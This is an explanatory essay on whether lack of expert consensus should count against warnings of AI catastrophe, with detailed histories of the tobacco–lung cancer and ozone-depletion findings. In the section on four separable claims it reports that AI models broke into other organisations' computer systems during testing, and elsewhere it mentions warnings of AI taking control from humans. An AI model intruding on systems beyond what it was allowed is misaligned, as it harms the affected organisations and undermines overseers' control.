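# Scientific consensus as a test of hazard warnings, and what divided expert opinion says about AI catastrophe

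## What is a scientific consensus on a hazard, and why use it to judge warnings?

A scientific consensus is agreement on a claim among nearly all the researchers who study it. Governments, courts and newspapers rely on consensus when they decide which warnings of harm to take seriously, because few of their members can weigh the evidence themselves. Scientists who warned that cigarettes cause lung cancer, that certain industrial gases were thinning the ozone layer, or that fossil fuels were heating the planet faced doubt at first, but official scientific reviews later confirmed their warnings. Other warnings never gained such support, and a few lost it after gaining it.

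No scientific consensus now supports warnings that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity or permanently take control away from it. Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, that experts have imagined many routes to disaster but that there is "no consensus on their likelihood". Days earlier, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had announced his resignation and estimated a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade.

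Critics of such warnings treat the division among researchers as a reason for restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, begin by asking how seriously governments should take the danger "given the lack of consensus among researchers". They grant that concrete evidence of an extinction risk might come too late to be useful. But they answer that governments have to set priorities and, for example, do not worry much about an alien invasion.

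Defenders reply that people once disputed the warnings about climate and tobacco too. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, points out that the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how far carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the Earth, ninety-four years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent objections to AI regulation with older objections to action on tobacco and climate. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer called the scientific case on climate "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The tobacco quotation supports the defenders' reply poorly, because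 the US Surgeon General had already judged smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1964. The doctor was resisting an official finding rather than expressing honest early doubt. His testimony better supports Casper and colleagues' main point, that an industry can keep demanding more evidence long after there is enough.

Another reply treats the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that experts in a mature technical field do not differ this widely about how a machine will behave. It also argues that the danger can arrive while the science is still young, because AI companies can make their systems steadily more capable without understanding how they work inside. In other fields, immaturity is usually reassuring. Physicists, for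 example, were nowhere near building an atomic bomb while they were still arguing about the basic properties of matter. The supplement concedes that disagreement does not prove the book's thesis, and advises readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

That advice gives little help to a legislator who cannot tell which of two eminent researchers has the better argument. Cotra takes the AI danger seriously but defends the slower route of basing policy on established science. She compares science to a court, which throws out hearsay even when it is informative. Peer review and replication take time, but they produce findings that people with very different starting beliefs can accept. She expects that if governments loosened the link between policy and established science, vaccine bans would be a more likely result than well-made AI rules.

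### What counts as agreement

A hazard warning is a public claim by one or more experts that some activity or process will cause serious harm. A warning is vindicated if later evidence confirmed its central claim, and a false alarm if later evidence failed to support that claim. Many warnings do not yet fit either category.

These definitions are based on evidence and deliberately leave out expert agreement. If a warning counted as vindicated because experts had come to accept it, "real hazards win agreement" would be true by definition. In practice, evidence and agreement are hard to separate because most people learn what the evidence shows from experts. A real hazard that experts never came to accept would not appear on anyone's list of vindicated warnings.

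Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, ties consensus to rigorous evidence built up over time and separates three activities that people often confuse: producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about it. A review can gather everything known on a subject without bringing experts any closer to agreement.

An assessed consensus is one that a formal body has certified after reviewing the evidence under set procedures. The IPCC is the usual model, and Bommasani describes how it works. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors from among them for expertise and for a balance of regions, institutions and disciplines. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through debate, without voting. Outside reviewers comment on several drafts. Where the authors cannot agree, they express the uncertainty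 in standard phrases tied to a scale of probabilities, and they may set out rival interpretations. An outsider can therefore find out who agreed to each sentence and how confident they were.

An expert survey asks researchers what they believe. It is quicker than an assessment, and its results depend heavily on the question. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their single greatest worry about AI. About 3% named a threat to human existence, and Karanam offers this as a corrective to media hype. But a researcher who thought extinction had a one-in-ten chance and worried more about misuse next year would not be counted in that 3%.

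Signed statements are even less informative, because nobody knows how many people saw the text and declined to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) says in one sentence that reducing the risk "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, by Veiga's count. Because the statement only sets a priority, someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. That many signatures shows that the worry is common inside the industry, but not what share of the industry, or of the research field, holds it.

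Regulators can restrict an activity before anyone has established that it does harm. Under the precautionary principle, they require less evidence when the possible loss is greater. A food agency that suspends an additive while it waits for test results has not found the additive harmful, and the suspension does not show that scientists agree it is. How much precaution to apply to AI is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against acting on speculative estimates of the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a broader view of the evidence policymakers may use, including simulations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as well as observed harms.

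### Four claims that people can accept or reject separately

"Do scientists agree about the hazard?" has no single answer, since a hazard warning usually bundles together several claims. On climate they look like this:

1. A mechanism exists. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat that the Earth's surface gives off, so adding more of it to the air warms the planet.
2. Harm is occurring. Human emissions have already warmed the planet and made extreme heat more frequent.
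3. Harm will reach a given size. If emissions follow a stated path, warming will pass a stated figure, such as 2°C, by a stated year.
4. The result will be catastrophic. Warming will bring about the collapse of civilisation.

Climate scientists agree almost unanimously about the mechanism of warming and how much has occurred so far. For future warming they give ranges, which depend on how much people emit. There is no scientific consensus that warming would cause civilisation to collapse. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the most important climate change uncertainty*, one contributor argues that the usual routes to collapse are hard to substantiate: the link from warming to more wars is speculative, wars short of nuclear war are unlikely to end civilisation, and rich countries could withstand mass migration from famine. This is one person's argument on a web forum, so it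 settles little.

People who contrast settled climate science with unsettled AI risk therefore tend to compare claims of different severity, namely that emissions have warmed the planet and that AI will end humanity. The equally severe climate claim is that warming will end civilisation, and researchers have not agreed on that either. Agreement on a milder claim about AI also does not imply agreement on the severe one. Veiga reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. A researcher can fully accept those disclosures and still think human extinction from AI is far-fetched.

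Loose vocabulary makes the levels harder to distinguish, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds it on both sides of the debate. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns of the danger, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on extinction, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing them. The analysis proposes reserving "existential risk" mainly for human extinction. "AI catastrophe" is slightly wider and means human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, caused by AI.

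### The consensus test as an argument

Few people who cite disagreement among experts write out the inference in full, and Narayanan and Kapoor, whose concern is what governments can justify, do not commit themselves to it. Spelled out, the consensus test runs as follows:

1. If a hazard is real, the researchers who study it come to agree that it is real.
2. If a hazard is not real, they do not come to agree that it is.
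3. The researchers who study this hazard do not agree that it is real.
4. Therefore this hazard is probably not real.

The premise that researchers do not agree can stop being true. Someone who applied the test to global warming in 1900 would have found Arrhenius's estimate but no body of scientists who accepted it, and would have dismissed a real effect. The other premise is that researchers eventually agree about real hazards, but it doesn't say when they will agree. The conclusion follows only if researchers come to agree on a real hazard within a set number of years of the first serious warning, and this warning is older than that.

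The lag is the time from the first serious scientific warning to an assessed consensus, and its length depends on which event counts as the first warning. Arrhenius's 1896 estimate identified a mechanism but did not warn of a hazard, because he thought a warmer climate would be welcome. Counting from 1896 therefore makes the lag for climate look longer than it was. The starting date is also hard to choose for AI. Veiga notes that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. If the count starts there, the warning has gone seventy-five years without a consensus, which makes it look weak. But the warning is only a few years old if the count starts with the first systems capable enough for anyone to test the idea on.

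Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for a field that changes this fast. Cotra thinks that rapid progress in AI could speed up agreement, since each new model gives researchers more to study. But she also reports a case in which progress made AI's effects harder to measure. A randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down a little. When her colleagues tried to study the tools of late 2025, the design no longer worked, because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI.

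### How much a lack of agreement should count

Disagreement among experts can be evidence against a warning without being proof, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

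The updated odds of the claim are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio, so a ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

Suppose a gardener plants an old seed that has an even chance of being alive, so the odds are 1 to 1. A live seed of this kind has a 10% chance of sprouting by day five and a 95% chance by day twenty. A dead seed never sprouts. If the soil is bare on day five, the likelihood ratio for "the seed is alive" is 0.9, because the probability of bare soil is 0.9 if the seed is alive and 1 if it is dead. The odds fall to 0.9 to 1, and the chance that the seed is alive falls from 50% to about 47%. If the soil is still bare on day twenty, the ratio is 0.05, and the chance falls to about 5%. Bare soil is much weaker evidence on day five than on day twenty because a live seed would probably not have come up by day five.

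For a hazard warning, the evidence is continued disagreement instead of bare soil. The top of the ratio is the probability that researchers would still disagree by now if the hazard were real. This probability is higher if consensus usually takes a long time to form, or if an industry pays to prolong doubt, as Casper and colleagues say happened with tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate. The bottom is the probability that researchers would still disagree if the hazard were not real. It is close to 1 if scientific bodies almost never endorse false alarms, and lower if they sometimes do. When the top and bottom are nearly equal, disagreement barely changes the odds, so a warning that was implausible to begin with remains implausible.

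## How was smoking officially found to cause lung cancer?

In 1950 most doctors smoked, and few believed that cigarettes caused lung cancer. In January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, at least in men. By then researchers had been publishing evidence for more than a decade, two eminent statisticians had disputed it, and several official bodies had accepted it.

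### The studies of the 1950s

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the increase to better diagnosis, while others suspected car exhaust, tarred roads or tobacco. Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, planned a study to find out. Both smoked, and according to Thun's *When truth is unwelcome*, they expected road tar and exhaust fumes to be the main causes.

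In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) used a case-control design, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who do not. Interviewers asked 709 lung cancer patients from twenty London hospitals about their smoking and, for each one, also asked a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about fourteen times higher among the men with cancer (647 to 2, compared with 622 to 27).

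Two non-smokers are too few to give an exact figure, but the risk also rose with the amount smoked. Among the men who smoked, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without cancer.

The interviewers usually knew which patients had lung cancer and might have pressed them harder about smoking. Doll and Hill tested for this with 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have the disease. These patients reported smoking about as much as other patients without lung cancer, so the interviewers had not noticeably inflated the figures.

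In the United States, Ernest Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a chest surgeon who smoked heavily, had published a similar study four months earlier. Of their 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers, compared with an estimated 14.6% of comparable hospital patients. About half of the men with cancer smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19% of the others. Thun puts the relative risk in this study at nearly 7 and counts three more case-control studies that found the same link in 1950. Doll later recalled "great reluctance" among cancer researchers and doctors to accept the conclusion. Thun attributes this partly to their own smoking and partly to a study design that was unfamiliar to most of them.

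All five studies began with people who were already ill. Doll and Hill next ran a cohort study, in which researchers record people's habits first and then track who falls ill. They asked British doctors how much they smoked and tracked the deaths among them. *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Burney, 1959) gave the lung cancer death rates as 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for those who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day. Doctors who gave up had lower rates than those who continued, especially if they had stopped at least ten years before. Because the doctors reported their smoking at the start of the study, a diagnosis of lung cancer could not have biased most of their answers.

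### Could something else explain the link?

The most prominent critic was R. A. Fisher, who had founded much of modern statistics. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), he accepted that smokers got more lung cancer but offered two explanations other than smoking causing the disease. Early lung cancer might irritate people's lungs and make them want to smoke. Or some people might carry genes that inclined them both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, in which case giving up cigarettes would not protect them.

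Fisher then looked for evidence that genes influence smoking. Fisher (1958), in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, reported on 51 pairs of identical male twins and 31 pairs of non-identical ones. Smoking habits clearly differed in 24% of the identical pairs and about half of the non-identical pairs. Critics replied that identical twins might copy each other more. Fisher (1958), in *Cancer and Smoking*, answered with a second group, mostly women, in which 27 identical pairs had grown up apart. Only 4 of those pairs differed in their smoking habits, so copying was unlikely to explain the similarity. He also pointed out that lung cancer patients in Doll and Hill's data reported inhaling no more often than other patients, and by his reading less often. He wrote that people who believed smoke caused the cancer should also believe that inhaling it gave protection.

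Joseph Berkson, head of medical statistics at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, worried that the people in the studies were not representative. In 1946 he had shown that two unrelated conditions can appear linked among hospital patients. *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* explains that this happens because people with two conditions are more likely to enter hospital than people with one. The cohort studies did not recruit from hospitals, but Berkson suspected selection bias there too, since people who are already ill may be less willing to answer a questionnaire. He also suspected a flaw in the method because smokers died more often of so many different diseases.

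In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, answered the critics in detail. Their best-known argument concerns how strong a hidden common cause would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *r*. If a share *p*₁ of smokers and a share *p*₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, smokers will get lung cancer more often than non-smokers by this ratio:

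ratio = (1 + (*r* − 1)*p*₁) ÷ (1 + (*r* − 1)*p*₀)

The ratio can never be larger than *r* or *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀. If smokers have nine times the risk, the gene must therefore multiply the risk at least ninefold and be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. In practice the requirement is stricter. If a gene multiplied the risk by 20 and 5% of non-smokers carried it, 87% of smokers would have to carry it to produce a ninefold difference. Cornfield and colleagues observed that nobody had found or even suggested such a factor.

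Fisher's twin data showed that genes have some influence on smoking, which is a much weaker finding than a gene nine times as common in smokers. The argument does not prove that no such gene exists, but it means that anyone who believes in one has to support a specific claim rather than a vague possibility.

The fifteenfold rise in lung cancer deaths was also evidence against the genetic explanation, because a population's genes do not change enough in a few decades to produce it. Fisher replied that the rise and the difference between smokers and non-smokers might have separate causes, and that smoking had lately increased far more among women than among men, yet lung cancer was rising faster in men. Doll and Hill had already answered this second point in 1950. The disease appears decades after people start smoking, and most women then old enough to get it had never smoked or had only recently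 begun. Later studies found more lung cancer among smokers who inhaled, which made the earlier results on inhaling less puzzling. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, a 1996 study tested Fisher's idea directly by comparing identical twins of whom only one smoked, and found more lung cancer in the smokers.

### From guarded statements to a committee

The US Public Health Service changed its position in steps. In 1954 it acknowledged only "some evidence of a statistical association", according to a 1957 Time magazine article. In 1956 it helped set up a study group with the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association. The group reviewed 16 studies from five countries and concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt".

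Surgeon General Leroy Burney was cautious at first. On July 12, 1957, he announced that more and more of the evidence suggested heavy smoking was "one of the causative factors" of lung cancer. In U.S. News & World Report's *The Truth About Smoking and Cancer* (1957), an interviewer asked why the government had put its finger on smoking as the cause, and the answer began "I wouldn't say we put our finger" on it. By November 1959, Burney was calling smoking the principal factor in the rise of lung cancer.

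In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians started its own review in 1959 and published it early in 1962. The College concluded without qualification that cigarette smoking is a cause of lung cancer and bronchitis, and judged that it probably contributes to heart disease.

In June 1961, four American health organisations wrote to President Kennedy to ask for a commission on smoking. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006), officials responded reluctantly, saying that experts still disagreed about how much lung cancer was due to smoking and how much of it people could prevent by smoking less. A year later Burney's successor as Surgeon General, Luther Terry, announced an expert committee to review all the evidence. Some campaigners saw the committee as another way to delay action.

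### How the 1964 committee worked

The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee (1964) describes in *Introduction, Summaries, and Conclusions* how its members were chosen. In July 1962, Surgeon General Luther Terry met representatives of medical societies, health charities, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette industry's lobbying body. They listed more than 150 scientists and doctors, and any organisation could strike off any name without giving a reason. They also removed everyone who had taken a public position on smoking and health. Terry chose the committee's ten members from the remaining names.

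These rules made the committee hard to attack as biased, since the industry could have rejected any member. They also kept out the people who knew the evidence best, including Wynder and Cuyler Hammond, who had led the American Cancer Society's large cohort study. Only one of the ten members was an epidemiologist and only one a statistician. The excluded experts could still advise the committee. The acknowledgements in the full report, the U.S. Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health* (1964), include Doll, Cornfield and Berkson, along with several tobacco companies.

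Terry asked the committee to judge only the health hazard and left recommendations for action to a later phase. The committee met in nine sessions between November 1962 and December 1963 and drew on 155 consultants. Subcommittees drafted conclusions, which the full committee debated and revised. Most accounts say that it reviewed about 7,000 articles. That figure appears to combine the more than 6,000 articles covered by an existing monograph with about 1,100 titles in a new bibliography.

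Nobody could deliberately expose people to a suspected carcinogen for decades, so the members had to decide what would justify the word "cause" without an experiment. They stated that statistics alone cannot prove causation and named five criteria, none of them sufficient by itself. Parascandola and colleagues extracted the evidence that the committee cited under each:

| Criterion | Question | Evidence on lung cancer |
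|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Nearly all of about two dozen case-control studies and all seven cohort studies found more lung cancer in smokers |
| Strength | How large is the difference? | Smokers in the cohort studies died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as non-smokers |
| Specificity | Is the link particular to this disease? | Smokers had higher death rates from several diseases, but the difference was largest for lung cancer |
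| Timing | Does smoking come first? | People took up smoking long before the cancer appeared |
| Coherence | Does everything else fit? | Risk rose with the amount smoked, deaths rose after cigarettes became popular, and autopsies found more abnormal cells in smokers' airways |

Laboratory evidence was weaker. Wynder had produced tumours by painting tobacco tar on the skin of mice, but attempts to cause lung cancer in animals with smoke or tar had mostly failed. The committee reached a judgement despite this.

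According to CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*, the Surgeon General's committee called cigarette smoking a cause of cancer of the lung and larynx in men, but only a probable cause of lung cancer in women. Studies of women were much smaller because fewer women had smoked heavily for decades. Doll and Hill, for example, had interviewed only 60 women with lung cancer.

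The committee also declined to call smoking a cause of cancer of the oesophagus or bladder. In the cohort studies, smokers died of oesophageal cancer about 3.4 times as often as non-smokers and of bladder cancer about 1.9 times as often, and there was less supporting evidence of other kinds. Researchers have since clearly linked both cancers to smoking. Parascandola and colleagues found that the committee applied its criteria unevenly, discussing timing and specificity only for lung cancer. But among the four cancers they examined, the committee erred only by being too cautious, missing two real hazards and endorsing no false ones.

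### What the report added, and who already agreed

Very little of the evidence was new in 1964, although the committee obtained some unpublished data from cohort studies still in progress, which let it combine results from seven of them. On lung cancer, it reached the same conclusion as the study group of 1957, Burney in 1959 and the Royal College in 1962. A New York Times editorial the next day described the finding as "now official; it could hardly have been otherwise" (quoted in The Pump Handle's *Public Health Classic Surgeon General's 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, 2012).

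The report's main contribution was a judgement that opponents would find hard to dismiss. Burney's statements had given one agency's view. The members of Terry's committee had declared no side, and the industry could veto them before they were appointed. The committee also explained what it meant by a cause and how it had reached its decision. The Royal College had not stated such criteria.

It is harder to establish how many researchers agreed beforehand. On July 6, 1957, six days before Burney's first statement, Fisher wrote of the statisticians he knew that "None think that the matter is already settled." Two years later Cornfield and colleagues wrote that people would generally regard the evidence as beyond dispute if it were not for the power of tobacco and its industry. The 1964 committee described a publicly declared consensus during the 1950s, citing the British Medical Research Council,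 the American Cancer Society and cancer societies in five other countries. These organisations' positions do not show how many individual scientists dissented.

Agreement was weaker among practising doctors. The physician Alan Blum told the Cancer History Project that two-thirds of the medical community smoked and that many "were just not buying into this association". By his account, the American Medical Association said almost nothing about smoking from 1964 until 1979, while accepting $18 million from the tobacco industry for further research.

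## How did the ozone warning of 1974 become an agreed finding?

The Surgeon General's committee had to explain deaths that had already happened, but when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in June 1974 that common industrial gases would destroy ozone, nobody had observed any such loss. They had inferred the danger from laboratory measurements and a simple model of the atmosphere. Over the next ten years official estimates of the damage rose and then fell, reaching their lowest point in 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. By March 1988 an international panel had blamed the loss mainly on chlorine from human activity.

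### The hypothesis

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. Sunlight constantly creates ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules, and natural reactions destroy it, so the amount depends on the balance between the two.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that react with almost nothing, so manufacturers used them in spray cans and refrigerators. By 1972 factories were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types. Molina and Rowland asked where the escaped gas went, and their answer had three steps.

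1. CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere. They barely dissolve in rain, they do not react with the chemicals that clean other pollutants out of the air, and the sunlight that reaches low altitudes passes straight through them. The amount in the air roughly matched everything that industry had ever produced.
2. Ultraviolet light breaks them up in the stratosphere. Above about 20 kilometres CFCs meet short-wave ultraviolet light that oxygen and ozone block from the air below. The light knocks off a chlorine atom:

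   CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

3. The chlorine destroys ozone and comes out unchanged:

   Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

   ClO + O → Cl + O₂

   Net result: O + O₃ → 2 O₂

Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, and a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The cycle stops when the atom reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride (HCl), which does not attack ozone. But hydroxyl (OH) can break up the hydrogen chloride and free the chlorine again. The amount of ozone lost depends on how much chlorine is free and how much is held in "reservoir" compounds such as hydrogen chloride.

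Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. Even if emissions stopped growing, concentrations would reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time. Any damage would keep increasing for some time after production stopped, because the gases take years to drift upwards. According to *The Hole Story*, a sceptical 1992 account in *Reason* magazine, the two chemists predicted that ozone would fall by 7 to 13% over the next hundred years.

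Molina and Rowland acknowledged that they had considered only reactions between gases. Almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaves on the surface of particles in the stratosphere, and that gap turned out to matter more than any of the uncertainties that official reviewers studied over the next decade.

### Why the Academy's estimates rose and fell

The basic idea won official support quickly. In September 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences verified the hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline of the controversy. Reviewers found it much harder to say how much ozone would disappear. The Academy's estimates of the eventual loss, if CFC emissions continued at about their current rate, changed with each report:

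| Academy report | Eventual ozone loss | Main change in the chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | Chlorine nitrate stores some of the chlorine |
| 1979 | 16.5% | A reaction that produces hydroxyl is much faster than assumed |
| 1982 | 5–9% | Reactions that remove hydroxyl are faster than assumed |
| 1984 | 2–4% | Further revisions to reaction rates |

In 1976, shortly before the Academy's first report, Rowland and Molina themselves drew attention to chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which forms when ClO combines with nitrogen dioxide. It holds chlorine in a harmless form for longer than chemists had thought, and including it in the calculations nearly halved the predicted ozone loss.

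The estimate then doubled because of a single laboratory measurement. In 1977 Carleton Howard and Kenneth Evenson measured this reaction directly:

HO₂ + NO → OH + NO₂

The reaction was dozens of times faster than the models had assumed. A faster reaction produced more hydroxyl in the stratosphere, which released more chlorine from hydrogen chloride. Jacobs (1980) reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion* that the Academy's panel now expected a 16.5% loss of ozone, half of it within thirty years.

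Around 1981 new measurements lowered the estimate of ozone loss. They showed that hydroxyl reacts faster than expected with nitric acid and pernitric acid, and both reactions use it up. With less hydroxyl, more chlorine stays bound in hydrogen chloride. *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), from the Academy's research arm, the National Research Council, therefore gave a much lower range than the 1979 report.

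Other official bodies did not always accept the Academy's figures. Jacobs noted that, according to a British government report, so little was known about ozone that such estimates were of doubtful significance. Brasseur, reviewing the Academy's 1982 report, wrote that official bodies' opinions on the subject had sometimes "sharply differed". The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had set up a committee to bring national findings together, and in November 1979 UNEP had both the American and British reports to consider.

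Measurements did not support the warning either. An industry assessment from October 1981, now in UNEP's archive, compared three statistical analyses of ozone readings from the 1970s. They estimated that ozone had risen over the decade by 0.8% (University of Wisconsin), 1.7% (Princeton University) and 1.0% (the chemical company Du Pont). Each estimate was smaller than its margin of error, so none was evidence of a real rise or fall. The assessment's forecast, which included the effects of carbon dioxide and jet aircraft, also showed no significant change until after 2000. CFC manufacturers argued that an international consensus had to rest on measurements rather than theory, and that there was time to take those measurements without significant risk.

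By 1984, according to Reason, the Academy had concluded that total ozone might even increase. This is consistent with the estimate of a 2–4% loss, which covered CFCs alone. In models that also included rising methane and carbon dioxide, those gases offset much or all of the loss.

The Academy never withdrew its judgement that chlorine destroys ozone, but it lowered its estimate of the harm as measurements of the chemical reactions improved. But every estimate came from models with the same omission, which more accurate reaction rates could not correct. One contributor to the 1982 report saw part of the problem. In an appendix published by the National Academies, the contributor complained that research "has focused too narrowly" on the total amount of ozone overhead, and too little on whether human activity might shift ozone between altitudes and latitudes.

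### The hole over Antarctica

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley Bay station since 1957 with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares the intensity of sunlight at different ultraviolet wavelengths. Scientists express the result in Dobson units. A hundred units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure, according to the US ocean and atmosphere agency (NOAA, 2026).

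In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in Nature that average October ozone over Halley Bay, Antarctica, had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. No model had predicted a loss like this. A NASA satellite had also recorded very low values over Antarctica, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors. When NASA scientists re-examined the data, they found that the loss extended across the continent.

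Farman and his colleagues suspected chlorine, because winds in the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed while CFCs had accumulated. The specific chemistry they proposed was wrong, and a correlation over one region could not rule out other causes. By 1986 researchers were considering three main explanations, each of which implied something different about the air inside the hole:

- **Air movement.** When the sun returned in spring, air might be rising from below and pushing ozone-rich air out of the region. In that case the hole should contain a lot of nitrous oxide and other gases from the lower atmosphere.
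- **The solar cycle.** The active sun of around 1980 might have created extra nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone in a cycle of their own. In that case the hole should contain unusually large amounts of them.
- **Chlorine on cloud particles.** Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that reactions on polar clouds were releasing chlorine from its reservoirs. In that case the hole should contain a great deal of chlorine monoxide (ClO) and very few nitrogen oxides.

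The cloud explanation addressed the gap that Molina and Rowland had mentioned in 1974. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica. The air becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere, and on the surface of their particles the two reservoir compounds react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, which removes the nitrogen that would otherwise bind the chlorine again. In spring, sunlight splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms. Chlorine nitrate therefore supplies much of the chlorine that creates the hole, although accounting for it had nearly halved the 1976 estimate.

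There was another difficulty. The 1974 cycle needs free oxygen atoms, and few exist in the lower stratosphere in polar spring. Luisa Molina and Mario Molina worked out a cycle that does without them. Two molecules of ClO join together, and sunlight breaks the pair apart:

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

2 (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

Net result: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂

Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo Station in Antarctica in 1986. Instruments on the ground detected raised levels of chlorine compounds and little nitrogen dioxide, which was strong evidence against the solar explanation. The test that persuaded most remaining doubters came in August and September 1987, when NASA flew research aircraft from Punta Arenas in southern Chile into the vortex. One of them, a converted spy plane called the ER-2, flew at about 18 kilometres, inside the layer where ozone was disappearing.

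James Anderson's group at Harvard had built an instrument for the ER-2 to measure ClO. On the early flights, ClO rose steeply as the plane entered the vortex, to more than a hundred times its usual level, while ozone was still fairly normal. By mid-September, ozone fell sharply wherever ClO rose, even in small patches at the edge of the vortex. The chlorine was present first, and the ozone disappeared over the following weeks. Without that sequence, a correlation on a single day might have meant only that two different kinds of air met at the edge. Other instruments found little nitrous oxide, which showed that the air had sunk from above rather than risen from below.

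Weather was still part of the explanation, since the vortex creates the cold that the clouds need to form. But air movement alone could no longer account for the loss.

### Two international reviews

Until the mid-1980s, national bodies had mostly reviewed the evidence separately. NASA's Robert Watson organised a joint review, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNEP, the European Commission and other agencies. About 150 scientists from several countries compared models, reaction rates and measurements in one three-volume assessment, so that governments on opposite sides of the regulatory dispute had a common account of the science.

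The 1985 assessment projected that global ozone would fall by several per cent if CFC emissions stayed at their 1980 level, and by more if they grew. It mentioned the new Antarctic findings but could not explain them. The scientists involved therefore agreed about the long-run danger from CFCs before anyone had shown that the gases had already depleted ozone.

In 1986 NASA set up the Ozone Trends Panel, with several of the same partners and again with Watson in charge, for the narrower job of finding out whether ozone was really declining and why. Satellite readings appeared to show large losses worldwide, but part of the instrument had darkened in space, and nobody knew how much of the apparent decline was due to that. More than a hundred scientists worked on the review. They went back to the records of individual ground stations, corrected calibration errors, and used the ground data to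 check the satellite readings. They also allowed for natural variation, including the solar cycle.

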